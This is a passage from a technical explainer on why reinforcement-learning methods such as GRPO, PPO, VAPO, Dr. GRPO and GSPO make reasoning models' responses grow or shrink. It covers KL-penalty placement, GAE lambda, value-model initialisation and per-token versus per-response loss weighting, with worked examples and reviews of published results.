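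Their explanation is that shorter responses probably incur smaller KL penalties. This explanation can't be complete, because returning to the reference model at full length would have reduced the penalty to zero. In a second run, the model came to solve all eight problems every time, again leaving only the KL term. They report that progress stalled in that run, but they don't report that length collapsed.

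How a program applies the KL term, including whether it puts the term in the loss or the reward, can account for the difference between theory and practice. In the version of GRPO that Mu and colleagues describe, the term is a separate part of the loss. Programs usually differentiate this form token by token, so the penalty on later tokens doesn't influence the decision to stop. The term only pulls the stop probability towards the reference model's. Wang and Xiong instead subtract the term from the reward. This penalizes each response for all its tokens, so stopping early avoids the penalties that further tokens would add.

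Placing the KL term in the reward is harmless at the exact optimum but risky during training. Suppose the model's wording has drifted from the reference by 0.01 nats per token, and training is slow to undo this because the drift is spread over thousands of contexts. Stopping sooner is then the quickest way to reduce the penalty. In the constant-p model, with a reference length of 10,000 tokens, the optimal mean length under this drift is about 100 tokens. This result doesn't depend on β, because the KL term is the whole objective. Fatemi and colleagues saw lengths close to this.

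The choice of estimator can make this worse. Programs rarely compute the full KL divergence and instead estimate it from the sampled token. The simplest estimate is the log ratio itself, log(π / π_ref), where π is the token's probability under the model and π_ref its probability under the reference. A common alternative is

π_ref / π − 1 − log(π_ref / π),

which has the same average but is never negative. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens. The model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reference gives them 0.4 and 0.6.

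| | Token A (reference 0.4) | Token B (reference 0.6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | +0.223 | −0.182 | 0.020 |
| Non-negative estimate | +0.023 | +0.018 | 0.020 |

Subtracting the log ratio from the reward penalizes token A and favors token B, which moves the model back towards the reference. Subtracting the non-negative estimate instead penalizes both tokens almost equally, so it hardly moves the model back. It is in effect a length penalty, because every further token still lowers the total reward.

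Neither mechanism can start by itself if training begins at the reference model, because the KL term and its gradient are both zero there. Rounding errors could start them, since Adam, the usual optimizer, rescales gradients and can turn very small ones into normal-sized steps. Whether any of this happened in the olympiad run depends on how that program applied the KL term. Two control runs on the same problems would help settle this. The first would set β = 0, so all the gradients should vanish and the lengths should not change, and a collapse would indicate a bug elsewhere. The second would move the KL term from the reward to the loss, or the reverse, to show whether the penalty on later tokens was responsible.

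## Passing the final reward back to earlier tokens

When the only reward comes at EOS, the training algorithm must assign credit to each earlier token. GRPO gives them all the same credit, while PPO relies on a value model's predictions. Errors in those predictions can change response length even when the reward does not depend on it. Two research groups ran PPO with length-independent rewards and nearly the same settings. Responses became much shorter in one group's runs and longer in the other's.

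### Temporal-difference errors and λ

Let s_t be the prompt plus all the text before token t, and let V(s_t) be the value model's prediction at that point. The temporal-difference (TD) error of token t is

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is the reward for that token. For an ordinary token r_t is zero, so the TD error is just the change in the prediction when the model adds the token. Nothing follows EOS, so its TD error is R − V(s_n), the final reward minus the last prediction, where n is the length of the response.

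Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the TD errors from token t onwards and gives later ones less weight:

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + … + λ^(n−t) δ_n.

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. These formulas leave out the discount factor γ, assuming the usual setting of 1. Lowering γ changes which responses are best, whereas lowering λ is meant to change only how the program estimates advantages.

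Suppose a response has two ordinary tokens followed by EOS, and the final reward is 1. The value model predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 before the second and 0.3 before EOS.

| | First token | Second token | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD error | +0.10 | −0.30 | +0.70 |
| Advantage, λ = 0 | +0.10 | −0.30 | +0.70 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.5 | +0.13 | +0.05 | +0.70 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | +0.50 | +0.40 | +0.70 |

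With λ = 0, the second token gets a negative advantage because the prediction fell after it. This helps if the token was a mistake from which the model later recovered, but hurts if the value model was wrong. With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is R − V(s_t), so the value model serves only as a baseline. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that the value model's errors then make the gradient noisier but don't bias it. A lower λ usually reduces the noise but lets these errors bias the gradient.

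### How far the final reward reaches

The final reward enters a token's advantage with weight λ raised to the number of steps between that token and EOS.

| λ | 10 steps before EOS | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 8,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | under 10⁻²⁰ | under 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | under 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

The remaining weight goes to the value model's predictions for the text between the token and the end of the response. With λ = 0.95, these predictions get 99.4% of the weight for a token 100 steps before the end, and most of that goes to predictions for the next few dozen tokens.

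The usual default of λ = 0.95 comes from work on simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout the episode. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that PPO with this default did considerably worse than GRPO on a set of mathematics problems, and that setting λ to 1 nearly closed the gap. It also argues that values are especially hard to predict in long reasoning, since the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

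*SeeUPO* (2026) proves that an exact value model leaves advantage estimates unbiased at any λ. If the value model is inexact, the paper bounds the bias by the model's largest error times (1 + γ − 2γλ) / (1 − γλ). This factor shrinks as λ rises if γ is below 1. Language models usually use γ = 1, where the factor equals 2 for every λ below 1, so the bound is the same at λ = 0.999 as at 0.95. The weight in the table is more useful, because the value model's predictions can bias an advantage only to the extent that the final reward has not replaced them.

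### Why responses shrank at ByteDance

Yuan and colleagues used a few dozen examples to teach a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to reason between a pair of tags before answering. Their verifier scored only the answer, giving 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. They followed two common RLHF practices, setting λ to 0.95 and initializing the value model from a reward model. Response length then collapsed. A KL penalty can't have caused this, because they had set the KL coefficient to zero.

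A value model copied from the reward model undervalued unfinished text, most of all near the start, because the reward model had learned to score text only at EOS. Copying looks sensible because both models turn text into a number.

In the summary that ended "leave me alone?", the reward model's outputs rose from −4.63 to 0.65 over the last five tokens. If a program used those outputs as value predictions, the last three ordinary tokens and EOS would have TD errors of 0.70, 2.10, 2.07 and 0.41. With λ = 0.95, their advantages would be 4.91, 4.44, 2.46 and 0.41, so all four would appear to improve the summary, the earlier ones most.

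From this pattern, Yuan and colleagues concluded that their model came to favor early tokens and therefore wrote less. A step is missing from this explanation. Most early tokens are ordinary ones, and reinforcing an ordinary token makes it more likely that the model continues. What matters is how stopping compares with continuing at the same point. Where the stop probability is p, the average push on the stop logit is

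p(1 − p) × (advantage of stopping − average advantage of continuing).

Both advantages subtract the same V(s_t), so an error in that prediction cancels when they are compared. The advantage of stopping contains the actual reward for ending there, while the advantage of continuing contains mostly predictions for slightly longer unfinished text. Suppose stopping now gives a wrong answer, which earns −1, and the value model predicts −3 for the unfinished text ahead. Stopping then looks better by about two points, even if 5,000 more tokens of reasoning would have made the answer right.

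Training corrects such a value model slowly. Its target at each position is V(s_t) + A_t, so with λ = 0.95 the target for an early token consists almost entirely of the value model's own later predictions. Accurate values spread backward from the end of the response over many updates, and meanwhile the policy learns to stop early.

### The two repairs

The first fix is to pretrain the value model. Yuan and colleagues froze the policy, sampled responses from it, and trained the value model with λ = 1, so that the target at every token was the final reward. When they then started PPO, response length no longer collapsed. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, accuracy on AIME was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect that the value model overfitted during the longest pretraining.

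The second repair, decoupled GAE, uses λ = 1 for the value model's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. The value model learns from real outcomes at every position, and the lower λ makes the policy update less noisy. Yuan and colleagues argue that this adds no bias, whatever the value function. That is true only when the policy's λ is also 1, because below 1 the advantage still includes later value predictions and their errors.

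They call PPO with both repairs VC-PPO. With a context limit of 8,000 tokens, the AIME results were as follows.

| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO, policy λ = 1 | 29.4% |

The paper's headline gain, from 5.6% to 49.0%, compares a run limited to 8,000 tokens with one limited to 16,000. GRPO reached 38.9% at 16,000 tokens. With the limit held at 8,000, the gain was still very large, from 5.6% to 41.9%.

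The ablation without decoupled GAE scored 29.4%, the same as the run with a policy λ of 1, and the two also match on a second benchmark. The ablation therefore probably set both λs to 1. If so, it shows the value of a less noisy policy update but provides little evidence about the effect of training the value model with λ = 0.95.

### What VAPO added

A later ByteDance project tested each repair by removing it. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both repairs and made λ depend on the length l of the response:

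λ = 1 − 1 / (αl), with α = 0.05.

The sum 1 + λ + λ² + … is about 1 / (1 − λ), so this rule spreads the weight over roughly 5% of the response. A 400-token response gets λ = 0.95, and a 10,000-token response gets 0.998. They also added four changes that don't concern GAE:

- a higher upper limit for PPO's clipping, which leaves more room for improbable tokens to become probable;
- equal weight for every token in a batch, instead of equal weight for every response;
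- an extra loss that imitates the model's own right answers;
- 16 samples for each of 512 prompts, instead of one sample for each of 8,192.

The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for plain PPO and 50 for *DAPO*.

| Component removed | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Value pretraining | 11 |
| Decoupled GAE | 33 |
| Length-dependent λ | 45 |
| Higher clipping limit | 46 |
| Equal weight per token | 53 |
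| Imitation of right answers | 54 |
| Repeated sampling | 55 |

Without value pretraining, the model collapsed even with the other six components, much as it did under plain PPO, where it answered directly without reasoning. This is the strongest evidence that the starting values caused the responses to shrink.

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that with the length-dependent λ, the weight of the final reward at the first token approaches e^(−1/α) as responses get longer. In *VAPO*, where α = 0.05, this weight is about two billionths, so early tokens still depend on the value model. The rule only extends how far ahead their advantages take later tokens into account. Wei and colleagues used α = 0.5 and 1.5 in their own language-model runs, which give weights of 0.14 and 0.51. For mathematics they also used α = 0.1, a setting that relies heavily on the value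 model's estimates. On mathematics, PPO with α = 0.1 fell behind GRPO once batches reached about 1,000 responses, while the other two settings tied with GRPO. Larger batches average out noise but don't remove bias from the value model.

Setting λ very slightly below 1 may be enough to reduce the noise. On a mixture of reasoning tasks, Venkatraman and colleagues got higher rewards with λ = 0.999888 than with λ = 1. At that setting, about 40% of the final reward still reaches the first token of an 8,192-token response.

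*VAPO*'s advantage has not held in every setting. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared it with PPO on two smaller Qwen3 models. With the 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on mathematics was 32.0% for *VAPO* and 34.6% for PPO. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 37.6% for *VAPO* and 37.5% for PPO. The PPO in this comparison already trained its value model on final outcomes, so it was a stronger baseline than the one that collapsed at ByteDance.

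Wang and colleagues also tested whether value models can identify helpful steps. They stopped responses at nine points, sampled up to 128 continuations from each, and used the share that succeeded as the true value. PPO's value model correctly predicted whether the value would rise or fall between neighboring points 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. Correcting the overall level of the predictions can therefore prevent a collapse in length without identifying which tokens deserve credit.

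### A theorem about average loss

Fatemi and colleagues studied the opposite change, in which PPO makes responses longer. Their theorem concerns the PPO loss, which is the quantity the optimizer tries to lower. Apart from clipping and other positive factors, it is minus the average advantage of a response's tokens. They assume that

- γ is 1 and the only reward comes at the last token;
- the program averages the token losses within each response;
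- every TD error before the last is at most ε in size;
- the last TD error, d = R − V(s_n), has the same sign as the reward.

The proof counts how often each TD error appears. The one at position k enters the advantage of every token up to k, with total weight 1 + λ + … + λ^(k−1). Far into a response, this weight approaches 1 / (1 − λ), which is 20 when λ = 0.95. The last TD error therefore adds about 20d to the sum of the advantages, and dividing by n gives the average loss:

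- for λ below 1, it is proportional to −d / (n(1 − λ)), plus an error of order ε / (1 − λ);
- for λ = 1, it is proportional to −d, plus an error of order εn / 2.

If d is −0.5 and λ is 0.95, the first term is 0.01 for a 1,000-token response and 0.001 for a 10,000-token response. If d is positive, the loss is negative and lowest for short responses. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favors longer responses when rewards are negative and shorter ones when they are positive.

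The error terms are worst cases, in which every TD error has the same sign. At 10,000 tokens with d = −0.5, the first term is sure to exceed the error only if ε is below 0.00005. But the TD errors before the end add up to the last prediction minus the first, so they can't all have the same sign for long while the predictions stay within a normal range. For the same reason, the average advantage at λ = 1 is R minus the average prediction, so the error there need not grow with length.

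Fatemi and colleagues nevertheless advise against λ = 1, partly because the value model's targets grew exponentially in one of their runs. With λ = 1 and a single final reward, the target V(s_t) + A_t equals R exactly at every token, so exponential growth under a constant reward of −0.5 suggests that another reward term or a programming error was involved. Yuan and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the value model because it made training more stable.

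### Four problems that the model never solved

To test the theorem, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on four olympiad problems that it failed even after many attempts. Responses could be up to 20,000 tokens long, and every one earned −0.5, the reward for a wrong answer in the required box. During training, responses grew longer and the loss fell, which the researchers present as direct evidence that minimizing the loss makes responses longer.

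This experiment is useful because its constant reward rules out a reward-based length incentive. The correlation between loss and length is weaker evidence, because under the paper's formula the loss falls whenever responses get longer, whatever the cause. The loss also falls as the value model learns to predict −0.5, since d then shrinks.

Even if longer responses have a lower loss, training doesn't necessarily favor them, because the optimizer can only change the probabilities of the tokens in a response the model has already written, not its length. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its introductory course on reinforcement learning, explains that a policy-gradient loss is useful only because its gradient is correct at the current parameters, and that its value does not measure performance. OpenAI's *Extra Material* says that driving this loss down on a fixed batch usually makes the policy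 worse.

A lower loss for short responses doesn't always mean that training favors them. Suppose every response earns −0.5, the value model predicts zero, λ is 1, and the program adds up the token losses instead of averaging them. A response of n tokens then has a loss of 0.5n, so shorter responses have lower loss. But because every token has the same advantage, the plain policy gradient doesn't push length up or down on average.

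### Why one group saw shrinkage and the other growth

The gradient itself does support much of what Fatemi and colleagues concluded. Take the constant-p model, and suppose every response earns R and the value model predicts the same number v for all unfinished text. All TD errors are then zero except the one at EOS, which is R − v. If the program adds up the contributions of all tokens, the average push on the stop logit is

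(R − v) × (1 − p) × (1 − λ) / (1 − λ(1 − p)).

The table assumes a mean length of 10,000 tokens, and the prediction of −3 is only an example of what a value model copied from a reward model might output. A positive push makes responses shorter. With λ = 1, the push is zero because the many ordinary tokens share the advantage of EOS and together cancel its effect. With λ = 0.95, only the last few dozen tokens get a noticeable share of that advantage, so almost nothing offsets the push from EOS.

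| Situation | R | v | Push, λ = 0.95 | Push, λ = 0.9999 | Push, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable problem, new value model | −0.5 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Unsolvable problem, accurate value model | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, value model copied from a reward model | −1 | −3 | +2.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Right answer, new value model | 1 | 0 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0 |

Both groups used λ = 0.95 but initialized their value models differently. Fatemi and colleagues initialized theirs randomly, so its first predictions were close to zero. Ending a response earned −0.5, less than the value model predicted for continuing, and responses grew. ByteDance copied its value model from the reward model, which predicted less for unfinished text than even a wrong answer would earn, so stopping looked better and responses shrank. Both runs gave negative rewards for wrong answers, so the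 sign of the reward alone doesn't determine whether responses grow or shrink.

The theorem also depends heavily on its assumption about d. Once the value model predicts −0.5 for every response, d is zero and this pressure toward longer responses disappears. Fatemi and colleagues argue that the predictions never reach −0.5, because their program also penalizes changes from the value model's previous outputs. This penalty is a property of their program, so in other PPO runs on unsolvable problems, responses may stop getting longer once the predictions reach −0.5. Their program also averages within each response, which has a separate effect on length that can occur even at λ = 1.

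Their experiments with solvable problems are harder to interpret. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight problems from MATH, and its average response length on MATH-500 fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, and its accuracy from 84.2% to 81.0%. The theorem predicts shorter responses when rewards are positive. But before this training, the model's right answers on MATH-500 averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. If the training problems showed a similar gap, shorter responses earned more reward on average, and an unbiased update would also have shortened the model's responses.

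Repeating the run on the four unsolvable problems with a pretrained value model would distinguish between the two explanations. If wrong value predictions caused the growth, most of it should disappear when the value model predicts −0.5 from the start. Any remaining growth would have to come from another part of the update, such as the averaging within each response.

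## Weighting long and short responses in the update

Loss aggregation is the rule for combining the per-token loss terms from responses of different lengths into one update. GRPO's original rule gives every response the same total weight, so a token counts for less in a long response than in a short one. Even if the reward ignores length, this can make wrong responses longer and right ones shorter, provided the model can distinguish the two from the text generated so far. Later methods weight all tokens equally, and researchers still disagree about which rule works better.

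### Three averaging rules

Ignoring clipping, each token's term is the advantage of its response times the gradient of the token's log-probability. Suppose a group has G responses to one prompt, response i has nᵢ tokens, and the whole group has N tokens. The three rules are:

- GRPO: (1/G) × the sum over responses of (1/nᵢ) × the response's token terms;
- DAPO: (1/N) × the sum of all token terms in the group;
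- Dr. GRPO: 1/(G × C) × the sum of all token terms, where C is a constant such as the maximum response length.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). One of its changes to GRPO is to drop the division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a group has two correct responses, of 200 and 400 tokens, and two incorrect responses, of 400 and 1,000 tokens, and that C is 4,000.

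| Rule | Weight of a token in the 200-token right response | Weight of a token in the 1,000-token wrong response | Share of total weight on wrong responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1/800 | 1/4,000 | 50% |
| DAPO | 1/2,000 | 1/2,000 | 70% |
| Dr. GRPO | 1/16,000 | 1/16,000 | 70% |

Dr. GRPO's weights are smaller overall than DAPO's, but a higher learning rate can make up for that. The two methods weight tokens in the same proportions within a group, but not between groups. If one prompt's responses are twice as long as another's, DAPO gives each token in the longer responses half as much weight, while Dr. GRPO gives tokens in both groups the same weight. The formula for DAPO above follows *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) instead describes DAPO as averaging over all the tokens in a batch,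 which can cover many prompts.

Dividing by response length is older than GRPO. PPO's formula sums the token terms, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO programs they checked divided by response length. They suspect that the practice came from pretraining, where programs pack text into fixed-size blocks and average over each block. Dividing by a constant does no harm there, but in reinforcement learning the divisor varies with the response.

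### What the division does to stopping

In the constant-p model, a response of n tokens with advantage A pushes the stop logit by A × (1 − np), which averages zero when all advantages are equal. GRPO's division changes the push to

A × (1 − np) / n = A × (1/n − p).

The average of 1/n is not p. For the model's length distribution it is

(p / (1 − p)) × log(1/p),

which is 0.0465 at p = 0.01. The average push is therefore 0.0465 − 0.01 = 0.0365 per unit of advantage. Responses with an advantage of +1 raise the stop probability on average, and responses with an advantage of −1 lower it.

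Two wrong responses, each with an advantage of −1, show how this happens.

| Length of the wrong response | Push without division | Push with division |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | −0.9 | −0.09 |
| 400 tokens | +3 | +0.0075 |
| Total | +2.1 | −0.0825 |

Without division by response length, the long failed response dominates the update, and the model learns to stop sooner. Dividing by length gives the short failed response 12 times as much influence as the long one, so the model learns to continue.

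The bias also arises when the stop probability varies with position. The undivided push, 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ), still averages zero and falls as the response gets longer. Dividing by n gives more weight to shorter responses, which have the more positive pushes, so the average is above zero unless all responses have the same length. The constant-p model probably exaggerates the effect, because it makes one-token responses the most common kind and these get the largest weight.

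DAPO also divides by response length, but it uses the total length of all responses in the group. If 16 responses all have an advantage of +1, the average push at p = 0.01 is about 0.0007, roughly one-fiftieth of GRPO's. With Dr. GRPO's constant divisor, the average push is exactly zero.

The division also weakens the pressure to finish before the length limit. A truncated response contains no EOS, so its undivided push is −A × np. If the program scores a 400-token truncated response as wrong, with an advantage of −1, the push towards stopping is +4 without the division and +0.01 with it. (Overlong filtering removes this push entirely.)

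### When a model can act on the bias

GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group. If right and wrong responses share one stop probability, the p terms cancel and the average push is just the average of A/n. This is zero when correctness and length are unrelated. When wrong responses are longer, as they usually are, it is positive. With advantages of +1 and −1, the group of four above gives

(1/200 + 1/400 − 1/400 − 1/1,000) / 4 = +0.001,

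so this group teaches the model to stop earlier. Under these conditions GRPO's division does not lengthen responses at all.

For wrong responses to grow, the model must give EOS a different probability in failing attempts than in successful ones. Suppose it has one stop logit for attempts that are going well and another for attempts that are going badly, and both initially give a mean length of 100 tokens. Right responses push the first logit up, and wrong responses push the second down. Once each has moved by 1, right responses average 37 tokens and wrong ones 270. If half the responses are wrong, these equal and opposite changes raise the overall average from 100 to 154 tokens.

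Because the advantages cancel within every prompt, the model has to detect signs of failure in its own text, such as a result that contradicts an earlier one. Detecting that the prompt is hard is not enough. Existing models do write more when they fail. On MATH-500, Fatemi and colleagues found that Phi-4, which is not a reasoning model, averaged 529 tokens for right responses and 1,107 for wrong ones. But those averages pool different problems, and hard problems take more tokens whether or not the model detects that it is failing. A better test would compare the probability of EOS just after the final answer in right and wrong responses to the same prompt.

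PPO can produce the same bias without this condition, because its advantages don't have to cancel within a prompt. In Fatemi and colleagues' PPO run on unsolvable problems, the advantages were broadly negative as long as the value model predicted more than the constant reward. The division by response length in their program would then have made responses longer even with λ = 1.

### Evidence that wrong responses grow

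Liu, Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO, and its wrong responses were substantially shorter. A version of Llama 3.2 with extra mathematical pretraining gave a similar result.

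This is the most direct evidence for the bias, because the reward was the same in both runs. However, Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra influence to problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. In a group of 16, a problem with one right answer has 48% of the influence of a problem with eight with this division, and 23% without it. Hard problems tend to have long responses, so removing the division could affect length too. A run that changed only the length divisor would separate the two effects.

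In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) also attribute the growth in response length to wrong responses. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a game of combining three or four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They tested both GRPO and a form of repeated supervised training in which the model generates answers, a checker labels them, and training raises the probability of the right ones. One version also lowers the probability of the wrong ones.

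| Method | Accuracy on Countdown | Length of wrong responses during training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.4% | Fell at first, then grew substantially |
| Supervised, right and wrong answers | 65.9% | Fell at first, then grew substantially |
| Supervised, right answers only | 53.6% | Stayed close to that of right responses |

Correct responses grew slightly under the first two methods and hardly changed under the third. Samineni and colleagues conclude that the growth in average length comes mainly from incorrect responses. They attribute it to GRPO giving every token in a response the same advantage and also dividing that advantage by the response's length. Only the division is a problem for length, because Dr. GRPO also gives every token the same advantage and its average push on length is zero.

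The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting, because removing the wrong answers changes much more than that, and the gradient formula Samineni and colleagues give for their supervised method leaves out the division by length. Selection could also explain some of the growth in length, because as the model improves, the problems it still gets wrong are increasingly the hard ones, which would have had long responses anyway. The bias should also have made right responses shorter, but they didn't get shorter. Perhaps longer answers to Countdown problems succeed more often, which would offset the bias.

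Mu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in three separate runs, using all responses, only wrong ones, or only right ones. They calculated the advantages from the full group before discarding any responses, so every advantage in the wrong-only run was negative. GRPO's division by response length should then lengthen responses even if the model can't recognize its own failures. They didn't compare lengths directly, but they tested each model with and without a cap of 8,192 tokens. A model that writes more should lose more accuracy under the cap.

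| Trained on | AIME 2024, no cap | Loss under the cap | AMC 2023, no cap | Loss under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 36.4% | 4.3 points | 71.1% | 3.0 points |
| Wrong responses only | 35.0% | 5.3 points | 68.8% | 4.8 points |
| Right responses only | 34.0% | 3.8 points | 69.5% | 2.4 points |

("No cap" here means the usual test limit of 32,768 tokens.) This is the order expected from the bias, and a 7-billion-parameter model gave the same one. Mu and colleagues interpret the losses differently. They see them as a sign that correct responses help a model fit its training conditions, which included a limit of 8,192 tokens. The two interpretations are compatible, since fitting those conditions includes finishing within the limit.

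A correlation between reward and length can easily outweigh the bias. Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on three sets of four AIME problems, which the model initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. In all three runs, accuracy rose and responses got shorter. If wrong responses were longer in these groups too, both GRPO's rule and an unbiased one would have pushed the model to stop earlier.

### The same division made GSPO's responses shorter

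Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) is a variant of GRPO that developers use for mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and a small update can change which ones. Verma reports that about 10% of tokens changed route in a single update of a 30-billion-parameter model. The ratio between a token's new and old probability then partly reflects the change of route. GSPO avoids this by using one ratio for the whole response,

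s = (new probability of the response / old probability)^(1/n),

and clipping whole responses instead of tokens. The exponent keeps the ratio close to 1, but it also puts a factor of 1/n in front of the response's gradient. GSPO therefore weights responses as GRPO does.

Under GSPO, though, the usual problem is that responses get shorter. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to clipping. PPO-style clipping removes a wrong response from the update once its ratio falls too far, and a right one once its ratio rises too far. The paper's settings allowed the ratio to rise by 0.0025 but fall by only 0.002, so wrong responses dropped out sooner and the remaining update gave more weight to right responses than to wrong ones.

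The constant-p model predicts the same outcome. When the advantages in the update don't sum to zero, the division pushes even a stop probability shared by all responses, by 0.0365 for each unit of surplus advantage. A surplus of correct responses therefore shortens all responses. Counting the clipped correct and incorrect responses separately would test this explanation directly.

The LUSPO correction multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the 1/n in the gradient and restores equal weight per token. Two models were trained with each method on the same mathematics problems.

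| | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens, GSPO | 2,611 | 6,757 |
| Mean tokens, LUSPO | 3,940 | 11,014 |
| AIME 2024, before training | 1.6% | 60.0% |
| AIME 2024, GSPO | 11.8% | 76.7% |
| AIME 2024, LUSPO | 14.7% | 83.6% |
| AIME 2025, before training | 3.6% | 57.2% |
| AIME 2025, GSPO | 11.2% | 59.2% |
| AIME 2025, LUSPO | 13.9% | 76.3% |

Responses were 51% longer with LUSPO for the smaller model and 63% longer for the larger one, and accuracy was higher in every comparison. With Dr. GRPO, which makes essentially the same correction, wrong responses were shorter. The two results are consistent because the direction of the bias depends on whether right or wrong responses have more influence on a given stop probability.

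The training problems also affected response length. When Liu, Yin and colleagues used GSPO to train a model that reads images on visual science and mathematics questions, response length collapsed. It grew when they added harder mathematics problems, even though the division stayed the same. LUSPO's responses were also longer than GSPO's on the mixed data, and its average score on six visual benchmarks was 45.9%, compared with 43.6% for GSPO.

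### Balancing right and wrong responses

Weighting every token equally also has a drawback, according to Huang, Zeng and colleagues. GRPO's normalized advantages give right and wrong responses equal total weight if each response counts once, but if each token counts once, whichever kind is longer gets more weight. In the group of four above, wrong responses get 70% of the weight because they contain 70% of the tokens.

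An alternative, Balanced Aggregation, averages over tokens separately for right and wrong responses, then weights the two averages by the number of responses of each kind. In the group of four, each token gets a weight of 1/1,200 in a right response and 1/2,800 in a wrong one. Each kind has half the total weight, but within each kind, longer responses count more than shorter ones.

They tested the three rules inside DAPO, on two models and two sets of mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over six benchmarks.

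| Model and training set | Per response (GRPO) | Per token (DAPO) | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

Balanced Aggregation came first in three of the four settings. Huang, Zeng and colleagues also conclude that per-token averaging suits the first model and per-response averaging suits the second. The evidence for this is weaker, because per-token averaging finished behind in the table's first run and had the higher peak accuracy in the last. They relate the difference between the models to response lengths, which varied more in the first model, while the second had a larger length gap between right and wrong responses.

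They treat the extra weight on long wrong responses as a bias, and they support this with the training loss, which stayed well above zero under per-token averaging and close to zero under the other rules. But the loss measures something simpler. Before any update, the loss of the example group under DAPO's rule is

−(200 + 400 − 400 − 1,000) / 2,000 = 0.4,

and under GRPO's rule it is zero. The 0.4 only records that wrong responses are longer. The gradient of the average reward really does include a term for every token, so a long wrong response should contribute more terms than a short one. Per-token averaging may still be less stable in practice, since it lowers the probability of a great many tokens at once, and its larger losses of accuracy late in training suggest that it was.

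Balanced Aggregation brings back some of GRPO's length bias, depending on how many correct and wrong responses a group contains. With eight wrong responses that share a stop probability of 0.01, the average push is about −0.0014 per unit of advantage. With only one wrong response, the average over wrong tokens is that response's average, and the push is GRPO's full −0.0365. The bias is therefore strongest for rare failures on easy problems and rare successes on hard ones.

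### Does a negative advantage lengthen responses by itself?

Fatemi and colleagues reject Liu, Chen and colleagues' account of GRPO. They argue that dividing by length does not by itself favour long wrong responses, because a longer response increases both the numerator and the denominator of its average loss. They base their own explanation on their second theorem, which states that when a response has a negative advantage, lowering the probability of its final token reduces the loss. They infer that a negative advantage is sufficient to encourage longer responses.

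If every token in a response has advantage A, the average loss is −A at any length, but the gradient for the stop logit still depends on length. Summed over the response's n tokens, that gradient is proportional to 1 − np, where p is the probability of EOS at each position. The first term is 1 because a response contains only one EOS, however long it is. Dividing by n leaves 1/n − p, and the 1/n term is the bias.

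The theorem is also true, but it leaves out the other tokens. Lowering their probabilities also reduces the loss and makes EOS more likely at each of those steps. The table gives the average push from each source at p = 0.01 when every response has an advantage of −1.

| | From EOS | From the other tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division by length | −0.99 | +0.99 | 0 |
| Division by length | −0.0461 | +0.0095 | −0.0365 |

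(The last row doesn't add exactly because of rounding.) Without the division, the two pushes cancel, so a negative advantage does not lengthen responses on average. With the division, the push from EOS is nearly five times as strong as the opposing one. GRPO therefore behaves as Fatemi and colleagues expect in a context where all advantages are negative, but the cause is the division they defend.

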